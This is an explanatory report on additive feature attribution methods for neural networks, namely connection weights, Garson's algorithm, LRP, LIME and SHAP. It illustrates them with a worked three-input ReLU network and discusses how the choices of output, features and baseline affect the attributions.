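# Additive feature attribution for neural networks: connection weights, LRP, LIME and SHAP

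## What an additive attribution is

An additive feature attribution explains a single prediction by giving each input a signed number, so that the numbers add up, exactly or roughly, to the prediction. A positive number means the input raised the prediction, and a negative number means it lowered it. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) gives the example of a model that predicts flu. A patient's sneezing and headache count towards the prediction, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. A doctor who sees this list can judge whether to trust the model.

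Researchers often compute such lists for neural networks, whose predictions come without explanations. In *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, Horst, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2019) trained networks to recognise 57 people by their walk, using joint angles and the forces between foot and ground during a stride. Recognition was easy enough that even some linear models identified nearly everyone correctly. The attributions added information a clinician might use. For one participant, they highlighted the extension of both ankles late in each step, while the foot was still on the ground, and the bend of the right knee and hip as the right foot landed.

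In this report, a *feature* is one input, or one group of inputs, that receives its own share of the explanation of a prediction. That share is a signed number called the feature's *attribution*.

### A network small enough to work by hand

A feedforward neural network turns inputs into a prediction layer by layer. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products, usually with a constant called the bias, and passes the total through a fixed function called the activation function. If the activation function leaves the total unchanged, the unit amounts to an ordinary linear regression (Mendez, Broadhurst and Reinke, 2020, *Migrating from partial least squares discriminant analysis to artificial neural networks*). The units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units. Training adjusts the weights until the predictions fit known outcomes, and the weights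 then stay fixed.

One common activation function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A hidden unit of this type is on when its total is positive, and it passes that total forward unchanged. Otherwise it is off and outputs zero.

Here is a network with three inputs, two hidden units and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + x₃)

f = 2h₁ + h₂

The feature x₂ has a weight of −1 into h₁ and +1 into h₂, and h₁ counts double in the output. Two inputs are enough to show the problem this causes.

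| Input | (x₁, x₂, x₃) | x₁ − x₂ | h₁ | x₂ + x₃ | h₂ | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 1, 2) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| B | (1, 3, 2) | −2 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

These sums are easy to follow, but not in a network of useful size. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) gives three reasons why deep networks are opaque: they have a vast number of parameters, complex designs and many successive non-linear steps. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) gives non-linearity as the only reason. This is right for calculating contributions, since a linear model with a million weights still has an exact contribution for every input. But size also affects whether a person can understand the result. Ribeiro and colleagues doubt that anyone can make sense of a prediction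 to which hundreds or thousands of features contribute, even if they can inspect every weight.

The methods that deal with this opacity are *post hoc*, meaning that they explain a finished model's predictions without retraining or simplifying it. Bach and colleagues, for instance, applied theirs to an image classifier that was already trained. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, distinguish this kind of explanation from interpretability, which they define as how far a human can predict, audit or modify a model's behaviour from its structure alone. An attribution does not make a network interpretable in that sense. It divides one output among the features, and a person who knows that division may still be unable to predict what the network would do with the next input. Attribution is one of several types of explanation. Others cite similar past cases, or state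 what would have had to be different for the prediction to change.

### Why a linear model is easy and a network is not

In a linear model, f(x) = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, each feature contributes its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, and the contributions and the constant b sum to the prediction. Horst and colleagues count this transparency among the main reasons why linear models are so widespread in the sciences. If the two ReLUs are taken out of the example network, it becomes a linear model too:

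f = 2(x₁ − x₂) + (x₂ + x₃) = 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃

For input A this gives 6 − 1 + 2 = 7. The feature x₂ unambiguously contributes −1 to this total.

A theorem by Taimeskhanov and Garreau implies that a linear model has only one possible attribution under four conditions. The method must measure every prediction against the same reference input x′, the *baseline*, and its attributions must sum to f(x) − f(x′). A feature with no influence on the model must get zero, and the attributions for a sum of two models must be the sums of their separate attributions. For a smooth model, any such method gives each feature the product of its slope and its distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that depends on the model's curvature. A linear model has no curvature, so the remainder vanishes and feature i gets wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ). *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) also states that linear models have a canonical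 attribution and that general non-linear functions need a new definition.

With the ReLUs restored, both hidden units are on at A, so the ReLUs change nothing and the formula still gives 7. At B the formula gives 2 − 3 + 2 = 1, but the network's output is 5. The difference comes from h₁, whose total at B is −2. Doubled, this would have lowered the output by 4, but the ReLU replaces the −2 with zero. With h₁ off, the network computes x₂ + x₃, so x₁ has no effect, and x₂ raises the output, although it lowered the output at A with the same weights.

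Every ReLU network behaves this way. *The Geometry of ReLU Networks through the ReLU Transition Graph* (2025) uses the term activation pattern for which hidden units are on and off at a given input. All inputs with the same pattern form a region with flat sides, within which the network is a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The example network has four regions, with the formulas 2x₁ − x₂ + x₃ (both units on), x₂ + x₃ (only h₂ on), 2x₁ − 2x₂ (only h₁ on) and 0 (both off). Each extra hidden unit can double the number of patterns, so a network with a few hundred hidden units may have far more formulas than anyone could list, although many patterns never occur.

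The coefficients in the formula that holds at A are the slopes of the output, as *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) explains, and they correctly describe what happens when an input changes slightly. But people usually want to know how much of the 7 is due to x₂, which requires comparing A with a situation in which x₂ is absent, and that comparison can cross from one region into another. Setting x₂ to zero in input A raises the output from 7 to 8, which suggests that x₂ contributed −1. Setting x₂ to 1 when all the inputs are zero raises the output from 0 to 1, which suggests that x₂ contributed +1. Both calculations are correct, but they differ because x₁ is zero in the second, so h₁ stays off and x₂'s negative effect through h₁ never appears.

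The methods do not all attribute the same amount of the 7 to x₂, and part of judging an attribution is knowing which comparison produced it.

### The additive form

The answers do at least have a common shape. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, start from the observation that a simple model is its own best explanation. A deep network is not simple, so a simpler *explanation model*, g, has to stand in for it. They define an additive feature attribution method as one whose explanation model has the form

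g(z′) = φ₀ + φ₁z′₁ + φ₂z′₂ + … + φ_M z′_M

or, in short, g(z′) = φ₀ + Σ φᵢz′ᵢ. Here M is the number of features in the explanation. The symbol z′ stands for a row of M switches, each of them 1 or 0. A switch at 1 means that the feature is present with the value it has in the case under study, and a switch at 0 means that it is missing. The number φᵢ is the attribution of feature i, which enters the sum only when that feature's switch is at 1. The remaining term, φ₀, is the value of g with every switch at 0, and so the point from which the explanation starts.

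A network cannot run on missing values, so another rule must turn each row of switches into an input it can process. Lundberg and Lee write this rule as hₓ (the letter has nothing to do with the hidden units). For input A, with zero standing for "missing", the row (1, 1, 1) becomes A itself, (3, 1, 2), and the row (1, 0, 1) becomes (3, 0, 2). For a photograph, one switch might control a patch of pixels, and turning it off might replace the patch with the average of its surroundings. The subscript x shows that the rule belongs to one input, so explaining A in this way does not explain B.

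The form is linear in the switches, not in the inputs. An attribution of −1 for x₂ means that x₂ = 1 contributes −1 in this case. It already accounts for the value of x₂, so it is not multiplied by that value. The form cannot express an effect that depends on which other features are present, such as "x₂ counts for −1 if x₁ is present and for +1 if it is not".

The example network has an effect of that type. With the other two features at zero, x₁ = 3 gives an output of 6, x₂ = 1 gives 1, and x₃ = 2 gives 2. An explanation model that matched all three outputs would need attributions of 6, 1 and 2, which sum to 9, but the network's output with all three features present is 7. The difference of −2 comes from x₁ and x₂ together, because one subtracts from the other in h₁. An additive explanation has no term for pairs, so to reach 7 it must include the −2 in the attributions of single features.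 Much of the disagreement between methods is about how to divide it among them.

### Completeness

An attribution has *completeness* if its numbers sum to the prediction minus the baseline prediction:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_M = f(x) − f(x′)

Lundberg and Lee call completeness "local accuracy" and require g to equal f(x) when every switch is at 1. Game theorists call it "efficiency". For the example network with a baseline of zeros, f(x′) is 0, so complete attributions sum to 7 at A and 5 at B. The additive form fixes only the shape of g, so it does not guarantee completeness. Some additive methods produce numbers whose total is only close to the prediction.

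The baseline can be something other than a row of zeros. According to *The Explanation Game* (2019), φ₀ is typically either the model's average output or its output for a baseline that suits the subject, such as an empty text for a model that rates the sentiment of a review. A baseline has to be chosen, because the required sum depends on it. The attributions for A must sum to 7 if the baseline is zeros and to 7 − 5 = 2 if it is B, so no single list of numbers works for both.

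Completeness is a weak test of an attribution's quality. Bach and colleagues show this with a deliberately bad method, which ignores the signs of the contributions in a linear model and divides the prediction in proportion to their sizes. The contributions at A were 6, −1 and 2. Their sizes add up to 9, so the features receive six ninths, one ninth and two ninths of the 7, or roughly 4.7, 0.8 and 1.6. Before rounding, these shares add up to exactly 7, so the attribution is complete. Yet x₂ appears to support the prediction, and under this method no feature can count against one. A correct total therefore doesn't show that the shares are sensible. For this reason, Lundberg and Lee add two further requirements, which together with completeness single out one set of attributions, the Shapley values.

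### Local and global explanations

Each explanation so far has been *local*, meaning that it explains one prediction. A *global* explanation describes the model over a whole dataset. In a linear model the two are closely related, because the weight wᵢ is the same everywhere and the local contribution is wᵢ times the feature's value. In a network they can differ. Ribeiro and colleagues warn that features that matter globally may not matter in a particular case, and vice versa. In the example network, raising x₁ by one at A raises the output by two, but at B x₁ can rise from 1 to 3 without changing the output. For a dataset full of cases like A, a global explanation would fairly describe x₁ as the most important feature, though that description would be wrong for B.

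The feature x₂ is even harder to summarize, because its slope is −1 at A and +1 at B. In a single global number for x₂, the two slopes either cancel or one of them is left out.

### Four families of methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) passes the output backwards through the network, layer by layer, until every input has a share of it. Local interpretable model-agnostic explanations (LIME) runs the network on many altered copies of the input and fits a simple model, the *surrogate*, to the results, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. Shapley additive explanations (SHAP) adds the features one at a time and averages the change in the output that each one makes over all possible orders. The connection-weight method multiplies the weights along every path from an input to the output and adds up the products.

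LRP, LIME and SHAP all explain single predictions, and Lundberg and Lee show that all three fit the additive form. The connection-weight method is older and fits the form less closely. The version in common use dates from 2004 and is global, meaning that it uses the weights alone to produce one set of numbers for the whole model. Mendez and colleagues note that when the hidden units act linearly, the network reduces to a linear regression and these numbers are its coefficients. Multiplying them by the feature values then gives a true additive attribution. Researchers also apply the formula to non-linear networks, where this result is not guaranteed. For those networks, the numbers indicate at most the direction and relative size of each feature's influence, and *Variable importance using connection weights*, the R Documentation page for a widely available implementation, advises against comparing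 them between models.

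## Deciding what to explain: output, features and baseline

Before any of these methods can run, someone has to decide which output to explain, which inputs count as features, what baseline to compare with, and what it means for a feature to be missing. Software packages have defaults for many of these choices, so users can easily get an attribution without noticing them.

### The output

An additive attribution divides up a single number, but many networks output more than one. A classifier scores every class, and a weather model may forecast the temperature in thousands of grid cells. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, note that most methods need one number, which can be a single element of the output or a summary such as a mean.

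The last step of a classifier is usually the softmax function, which turns the class scores z into probabilities that sum to 1:

p_c = e^(z_c) / Σₖ e^(z_k)

Suppose that the example network's output f is the score for one class, and that the only other class always scores 5. For input A the scores are 7 and 5, which gives the first class a probability of 0.88. Adding 10x₃ to both scores raises them to 27 and 25 at A, but the probability is still 0.88 because it depends only on the difference between the scores. An explanation of the probability therefore need not change, but an explanation of the score, with a baseline of zeros, gives x₃ an extra 20. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs could produce networks with the same probabilities but very different explanations of the class score.

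Probabilities have a different problem because they flatten out near 0 and 1. When the gap between the two scores is 2, the slope of the probability with respect to the class score is about 0.1. When the gap is 10, the slope is about 0.00005, so a method that relies on slopes produces attributions close to zero, even though the network is nearly certain.

Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities to scores, except for methods that suffer from vanishing slopes, such as Grad-CAM, which uses slopes to draw heatmaps over images. They expect probabilities to suit integrated gradients, which averages the slopes along a straight line from the baseline to the input. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) found the opposite in its experiments. Heatmap methods of the Grad-CAM type did better with probabilities and integration methods did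 better with scores, so there is no safe general rule.

Which output to explain depends on what the explanation is for. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) proves that a Grad-CAM heatmap for a probability is a weighted sum of differences between the target class's score heatmap and those of the other classes. The probability heatmap therefore shows why the network favoured the target class over the others, whereas a heatmap for the score alone can also highlight regions that support another class. With two classes, explaining the difference between the scores (here 7 − 5 = 2) gives the same comparison without the probability's flattening.

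When a network forecasts a map, the output to explain is usually either one grid cell or a regional mean. Explaining single cells keeps the local detail, but covering a region takes one explanation per cell. A regional mean needs only one explanation, but opposite effects within the region cancel. If an input raises the forecast temperature by two degrees in half the region and lowers it by two in the other half, its effect on the mean is zero.

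Another option is to explain every output separately and add up the sizes of the attributions, which prevents cancellation but loses the signs. Higgs and colleagues tried this on a network that forecasts the three variables of the Lorenz-63 system, a simple chaotic model of convection. The totals correctly showed that y was the most important input, but only the separate explanations showed that y mattered largely through its effect on the forecast of z.

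### The features

In a photograph or a map, each feature can be a single pixel or a whole region. Grouping inputs into one feature shortens the list and can also remove joint effects. In the example network, the joint effect of −2 at A came from x₁ and x₂. If they form one group, the group on its own produces an output of 5 and x₃ on its own produces 2. These add up to 7, so no joint effect is left to divide. But the group's 5 doesn't show that x₂ lowered the output.

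Grouping features makes most sense when they are related. Higgs and colleagues suggest "super-features" such as neighbouring areas or physically linked variables. *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) proposes combining the Shapley values of dependent variables into one value per group.

Categorical features raise a similar question. Networks need numbers, so programmers often use one-hot encoding, which gives each category its own column. The column that applies contains a 1 and the others contain 0. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (Patel, 2026) used census data in which this encoding turned 12 features into 106 columns. Occupation alone would have received 15 attributions. LIME can also alter the columns independently, which creates people with two occupations or none. Patel avoided both problems by explaining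 the original 12 features and treating the encoding as part of the model.

Patel mainly asked whether it matters if a numerical feature enters as a raw value or as a bin, such as an age range. The model was a random forest (an average of many decision trees) rather than a neural network, but LIME and SHAP can treat either as a black box. It used US census data from 1994 to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000. Patel trained the forest once on exact ages and left it unchanged. In six further conditions, Patel replaced each exact age with the midpoint of its bin, using three, five or ten bins that either had equal widths or held roughly equal numbers of people.

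Patel explained the predictions for the same 120 people in every condition, using LIME and KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that samples combinations of features. Both methods sample randomly, so their results vary a little even when nothing else changes. To measure this noise, Patel reran each method on the exact ages with different random seeds. The median change in the attribution of age was 0.00036 for KernelSHAP and 0.00226 for LIME. The next table compares the effect of binning with this noise. KernelSHAP's numbers are in units of probability and LIME's are slopes, so only the ratios are comparable between the two methods.

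| Bins for age | KernelSHAP: median change | Multiple of noise | LIME: median change | Multiple of noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, equal width | 0.0215 | 59 | 0.0073 | 3.2 |
| 5, equal width | 0.0033 | 9.1 | 0.0013 | 0.59 |
| 10, equal width | 0.0012 | 3.4 | 0.0001 | 0.06 |
| 3, equal numbers | 0.0062 | 17 | 0.0026 | 1.15 |
| 5, equal numbers | 0.0036 | 9.9 | 0.0022 | 0.99 |
| 10, equal numbers | 0.0009 | 2.4 | 0.0002 | 0.10 |

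Binning changed KernelSHAP's attributions by more than their noise in all six conditions, but LIME's in only two. This doesn't make LIME more trustworthy, because its noise is larger and can hide larger changes. SHAP attributions also have to satisfy completeness, so they must respond when the prediction changes, while a LIME slope can stay the same. Patel could not separate these two explanations. A ratio of change to noise below 1 also doesn't mean that binning had no effect, because Patel used the same random seed before and after binning but different seeds to measure the noise.

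Some of the KernelSHAP changes are also too small to matter much. With ten bins, the attribution of age moved by about a tenth of a percentage point. With three bins of equal width, it moved by about two percentage points, but that binning turned every age below 41 into 29, so the forest received different information. Patel proves that KernelSHAP's result is exactly what it would give for the unchanged forest with rounded ages in both the case and the baseline data, which means the change is not an error by KernelSHAP.

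The result is useful because the usual checks would have missed it. The predicted class changed for at most 5.8% of people. The forest's AUC, which measures how well it ranks cases (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), fell from 0.914 to no lower than 0.910. Yet depending on the condition, 45% to 94% of people kept the same predicted class while the shift in their KernelSHAP attribution for age was larger than 95% of the noise measurements. The order of the features hardly changed, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979. Readers who only want the top three features could therefore ignore the binning in this dataset, but anyone quoting the size of age's contribution should say how age entered the model.

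### The baseline

If temperature has a weight of 0.5 in a linear model, its contribution on a 20 °C day is 0.5 × (20 − baseline). This is 10 with a baseline of 0 °C and 1 with a baseline of 18 °C. Both are correct, since each is the difference between the day's prediction and the prediction for a day at the baseline temperature.

The meaning of a zero baseline depends on the units. The same day's temperature is 293.15 kelvin, and a baseline of zero kelvin gives a contribution of 146.6. Researchers often standardize inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation, and a baseline of zero then means an average value. *Carefully choose the baseline* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) warns that a zero baseline also gives no credit to any feature whose value is zero. A drought forecast might depend heavily on a month without rain, but rainfall would get an attribution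 of zero.

The mean is a sensible baseline for finding what is unusual about a case, but the average input may be one that never occurs. For example, the average of several occupation codes is not an occupation.

Using a sample of real cases as the baseline avoids this. *Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (2021) shows that when absent features take their values from such a sample, the Shapley values are the average of those computed against each case separately. Using the sample's mean as the baseline can give different results. Suppose the sample consists of the inputs A and B from the example network, whose outputs are 7 and 5. The average output is 6, so the attributions for A must sum to 7 − 6 = 1. But the mean of the two inputs is (2, 2, 2), where the output is 4, so against that baseline the attributions must sum to 7 − 4 = 3. In a linear model the two sums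 would be equal.

The size and make-up of the background sample also affect the attributions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) argues that changing the sample changes the quantity being estimated, not just the accuracy of the estimate. More computing time will therefore not make attributions from two different samples agree.

The baseline can also be a physically meaningful state. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a small network to take a map of one year's temperatures and estimate the global mean temperature with natural year-to-year variation removed. They explained its estimate of 15.4 °C for a simulated 2022 against four baselines.

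| Baseline | Network's output there | Attributions sum to | Regions that stood out |
|---|---|---|---|
| All zeros | about 0 °C | 15.4 | Tropics and subtropics |
| Mean of 1850–1880 | 14.1 °C | 1.3 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, the Americas, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |
| 2025 | 15.7 °C | −0.3 | Northern Pacific, Southern Ocean |
| Mean of 2070–2100 | 18 °C | −2.6 | Himalayas, eastern Asia, North America, Southern Ocean, northern Pacific |

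With a baseline of zero, the attributions explain why the planet is not at freezing point, which is true but of little interest to someone studying climate change. With a baseline of 1850–1880, they show which regions led the network to predict a warmer world than in that period. The Himalayas contribute much more with this baseline than with zero. Mamalakis and colleagues used both integrated gradients and a version of SHAP, and for any given baseline the two gave almost identical maps. The choice of baseline affected the maps far more than the choice of method, but the task was nearly linear, and the methods could disagree more on a harder one.

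For classifiers, Mamalakis and colleagues see less need for several baselines, because the classes already provide the comparison. They recommend a single uninformative baseline input, to which the network assigns equal probability for every class.

### What it means for a feature to be absent

SHAP and several other methods need the network's output when only some features are known. A *value function*, v(S), supplies this number for any set S of known features. There are two main versions. Write x_S for the known values, X_R for the remaining features, and E for an average:

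Interventional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) ]

Conditional: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_R) | X_S = x_S ]

The interventional value function, also called marginal, fills in the absent features with values from the baseline data, regardless of the known features. The conditional value function, also called observational, fills them in with values that are likely given the known features. For example, if the known feature is that a person is 17, the interventional function may fill in a doctorate as their education.

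Suppose that in the example network's data x₂ is always a third of x₁, as it is in A. If x₁ = 3 and x₃ = 2 are known and the baseline is all zeros, the interventional version sets x₂ to 0, and the output is f(3, 0, 2) = 8. The conditional version sets x₂ to 1, because x₁ = 3 implies x₂ = 1, and the output is f(3, 1, 2) = 7. The two versions agree when the baseline is the data distribution and the features are independent.

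The input (3, 0, 2) is an *off-manifold input*, an artificial input unlike anything in the data. Nothing in training ensures that the network's output is sensible for such inputs. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model whose third feature is the product of the first two. When the third feature is filled in separately, it almost never equals that product, but the explanation still uses the model's output for the resulting input.

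In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) measured how often interventional Shapley values are wrong, using synthetic data for which they knew the correct explanation. Each case had 20 features that normally agreed with one another, but in 1% of cases, the outliers, the first five features disagreed with the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation of an outlier should give those five features the five largest attributions. Interventional Shapley values did not do this for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level, because mixing values from different cases had itself created outliers. Conditional values made far fewer errors, but Frye and colleagues had written the data-generating formula themselves and could sample from the exact conditional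 distributions, which nobody can do with real data.

With real data, the conditional version needs a separate distribution for every set of known features. For d features there are 2^d such sets, or about a million when d is 20. Researchers therefore fit a second model to estimate how the features depend on each other, and any errors in that model affect the explanation. Aas and colleagues used Gaussian distributions among other approaches, Frye and colleagues trained neural networks, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses large models pretrained on tables.

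Conditional values also depend on which features are in the explanation, even if the model ignores some of them. Kumar and colleagues show this with an exact copy of a feature. Suppose that knowing feature B raises the prediction by 6 when nothing else is known and by 3 when feature A is known. B's value is the average over both orders, 4.5. If the explanation also includes a copy of B that the model ignores, the values of B and its copy add up to 5 and A's value falls by 0.5, although the model's predictions are the same.

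The main argument for the interventional version is causal. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that a model's inputs cause its output, whatever causes what in the outside world. To find the effect of one input, we should set it and leave the others alone, as in an experiment. In their example, the model is f = x₁, and a second feature x₂ always equals x₁ in the data. Both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the interventional Shapley value of x₂ is 0, and the conditional one is 1/4. The model never uses x₂, so 1/4 is wrong as a description of what the model computes.

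Conditional attribution may be the right choice when the question is whether a network's predictions still reflect information about a feature, even if the network no longer uses that feature directly. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict income and then adjusted it to reduce its dependence on sex. The adjusted network made the same predictions as the original in 98.5% of cases, but its interventional attribution for sex fell to zero. An auditor who saw only the interventional attribution could conclude that the bias had gone. The conditional values barely changed, because other features still carried information about sex.

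*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues for this reason that the choice depends on the application. In a test with loan data, they ranked each applicant's features by attribution and set the top ones to their average values. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with interventional rankings. The test was bound to favour these rankings, since in a linear model a feature's interventional attribution is exactly how much the output changes when that feature is set to its average, but this change is also what a rejected applicant wants to know.

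Their other test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. The model tended to rely on one gene from each correlated group, which was not always one of the 40. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40. Chen and colleagues found that a model that shares weight among correlated genes could also spread the credit without conditional values.

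Researchers disagree about which version is standard. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional one standard, while *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (2026) finds that the interventional one dominates recent work and the most common software. The interventional version also has an advantage with readers. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity ratings to a variant that fills in each absent feature independently of the others, which produces even more off-manifold inputs.

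The interventional version is the better default for explaining what a particular network computes, as long as someone checks how unrealistic the filled-in inputs are. If strongly dependent features make them very unrealistic, grouping those features often helps more than switching to the conditional version. In the example from Janzing and colleagues, grouping x₁ and x₂ gives the combined feature an attribution of 1/2 under either value function and removes the impossible combinations.

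## Reading importance from the connection weights

Connection-weight methods use only the network's weights, without running it, so they avoid most choices about baselines and missing features. The idea comes from regression, where a large coefficient means that a feature has a strong influence.

In a network with a hidden layer, no single weight plays this role. Each feature has a route to the output through every hidden unit, and each route has two weights. Write wᵢⱼ for the weight from feature i to hidden unit j, and uⱼ for the weight from hidden unit j to the output. The product wᵢⱼuⱼ is the effect of that route on the output, as long as the hidden unit passes on its total unchanged. The example network has these products:

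| Feature | Route through h₁ | Route through h₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 1 × 2 = 2 | 0 × 1 = 0 | 2 |
| x₂ | −1 × 2 = −2 | 1 × 1 = 1 | −1 |
| x₃ | 0 × 2 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 |

The connection-weight approach simply uses the sums in the last column:

Cᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼuⱼ

These sums equal the coefficients of the example network without its ReLUs. Kingston, Maier and Lambert, in *Understanding the Mechanisms Modelled by Artificial Neural Networks for Hydrological Prediction*, take the sums from Olden and Jackson (2002). Mak and Blanning (1998), in *An Empirical Measure of Element Contribution in Neural Networks*, describe an earlier measure by Yoon and colleagues that adds the same signed products and then scales them into relative contributions.

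### Garson's algorithm

Garson's algorithm, published in 1991, ignores the signs and works out percentages:

1. Take the absolute value of every product.
2. Within each hidden unit, divide each feature's product by the total for that unit.
3. Add up each feature's shares over all hidden units.
4. Divide by the grand total, so that the results sum to 100%.

In h₁, the products for x₁ and x₂ both have size 2, so each feature gets half. In h₂, x₂ and x₃ get half each. The shares add up to ½ for x₁, 1 for x₂ and ½ for x₃, or 25%, 50% and 25% of the total.

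All the products in a hidden unit contain the same output weight, so it cancels in the second step. *Construction of a Robust Cofactor Self-Sufficient Bienzyme Biocatalytic System for Dye Decolorization* (2019) gives the full formula and then a simplified one without output weights. The output weight also cancels in Kingston and colleagues' formulas and in the code of a popular R package, NeuralNetTools (*Variable importance using Garson's algorithm*), which multiplies by the output weight and then divides it out.

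Mak and Blanning give a different formula under Garson's name. It calculates the shares from the input weights alone and then multiplies them by the size of the output weight:

Σⱼ |uⱼ| × |wᵢⱼ| / Σₖ |wₖⱼ|

Here h₁ counts double, and the percentages are 33, 50 and 17. *Prediction of thermodynamic properties of aqueous carbohydrates solution* (2025) also keeps the output weight, but prints it without the absolute value. In the formula as printed, a hidden unit with a negative output weight can reduce a feature's importance.

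| Method | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connection weights | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Garson, output weight cancels | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Garson, output weight kept | 33% | 50% | 17% |

Anyone who reports Garson percentages should therefore print the formula they used. Neither version is satisfactory. If the output weight of h₁ were 0.001 instead of 2, x₁ would have almost no effect on the output, but the version in which the output weight cancels would still give it 25%.

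The other version can give different answers for networks that compute the same function. Making both input weights of h₁ ten times larger and its output weight ten times smaller leaves every prediction unchanged, but the importance of x₁ falls from 33% to 8% and that of x₃ rises from 17% to 42%. The connection-weight approach handles both cases correctly because it uses the whole product.

### Opposing routes

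Both versions of Garson's algorithm make x₂ the most important feature, although one route from x₂ lowers the output and the other raises it. Kingston and colleagues object that taking absolute values makes opposing routes increase a feature's importance, when they should reduce it.

The same thing probably happened in Mak and Blanning's own example. They trained a network on the judgements of 36 MBA students about whether a firm should launch a new product. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs and three hidden units. The firm's financial strength counted against a launch in one hidden unit and in favour of it in another. Garson's algorithm ranked financial strength second, while both signed measures ranked the cost of developing the market second.

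However, opposing routes cancel only when both hidden units respond to the feature at the same time. In the example network, both respond at A, but h₁ is off at B. So a signed sum may not always be the better measure of importance.

### The 2004 simulation

Researchers have tried to settle the matter by experiment. In *Review and comparison of methods to study the contribution of variables*, Gevrey, Dimopoulos and Lek compared seven methods, including one based on the connection weights. They used real data, for which nobody knew the true importance of the variables.

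Olden, Joy and Death (2004), in *An accurate comparison of methods for quantifying variable importance*, generated artificial data with numerical relationships they had chosen, so they could compare each method's ranking of the variables with the true ranking. The average similarity was 0.92 for connection weights and between 0.28 and 0.74 for the other methods. Only connection weights consistently ranked all the variables correctly, while the other methods identified the first few at best. Garson's algorithm, then the most common method in ecology, came last.

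Later users have often treated this result as general. For example, *Estimating How Sounds Modulate Orientation Representation in the Primary Visual Cortex* (2022) cites it as showing that connection weights are the best method for measuring variable importance accurately.

But in a new simulation, Fischer (2015), in *How to determine the unique contributions of input-variables*, found that Garson's algorithm did better than connection weights in every sample. Fischer also argued that most earlier comparisons had the same methodological shortcomings.

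One possible reason for the conflict is that "importance" can mean different things in a non-linear network. Suppose that the three inputs of the example network vary independently, each following a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and the same spread. Each hidden unit is then on half the time, and the slopes are:

| Hidden units on | Fraction of cases | Slope for x₁ | Slope for x₂ | Slope for x₃ |
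|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 1/6 | 2 | −1 | 1 |
| Only h₁ | 1/3 | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Only h₂ | 1/3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 1/6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Average slope** | | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| **Average size of slope** | | 1 | 1.17 | 0.5 |

The connection weights of 2, −1 and 1 are exactly twice the average slopes, so their signs give the correct average direction of each effect. But x₂ is the most important feature by the average size of the slope, and Garson's algorithm also ranks it first. The version of the algorithm that keeps the output weight ranks all the features correctly. This is partly luck, since x₁ would score slightly higher than x₂ if the slopes were squared before averaging.

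In a linear model the slopes never change, so this ambiguity doesn't arise and opposing routes do cancel. The 2004 result should therefore carry over to networks that behave almost linearly on their data. It is much weaker evidence about strongly non-linear networks, especially after Fischer's result.

### When a hidden unit is off

The connection weights can be badly wrong about a single prediction. At B, the output rises by 1 when x₂ rises by 1, but the connection weight of x₂ is still −1. Multiplying each connection weight by its input and adding the results gives 1, which is what the network would output without its ReLUs. The actual output is 5.

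Mak and Blanning had already identified the cause in 1998. The signed sums and Garson's algorithm both use the weights into and out of a hidden unit, but they leave out how strongly the unit's output responds to its own total. Mak and Blanning added this as a third factor, dⱼ, averaged over the training cases:

Σⱼ wᵢⱼdⱼuⱼ

They used smooth activation functions, but the formula also works for ReLUs, where dⱼ is the fraction of cases in which unit j is on. If all the cases are like B, d₁ is 0 and d₂ is 1. The formula then gives 0, 1 and 1, and multiplying by the inputs gives the correct total, 0 + 3 + 2 = 5.

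The correction works less well on mixed data. If half the cases are like A and half are like B, d₁ is ½ and d₂ is 1. The result for x₂ is −1 + 1 = 0, even though x₂ affects the output in every case. A result near zero can therefore mean either that a feature has no effect or that it has opposite effects in different cases.

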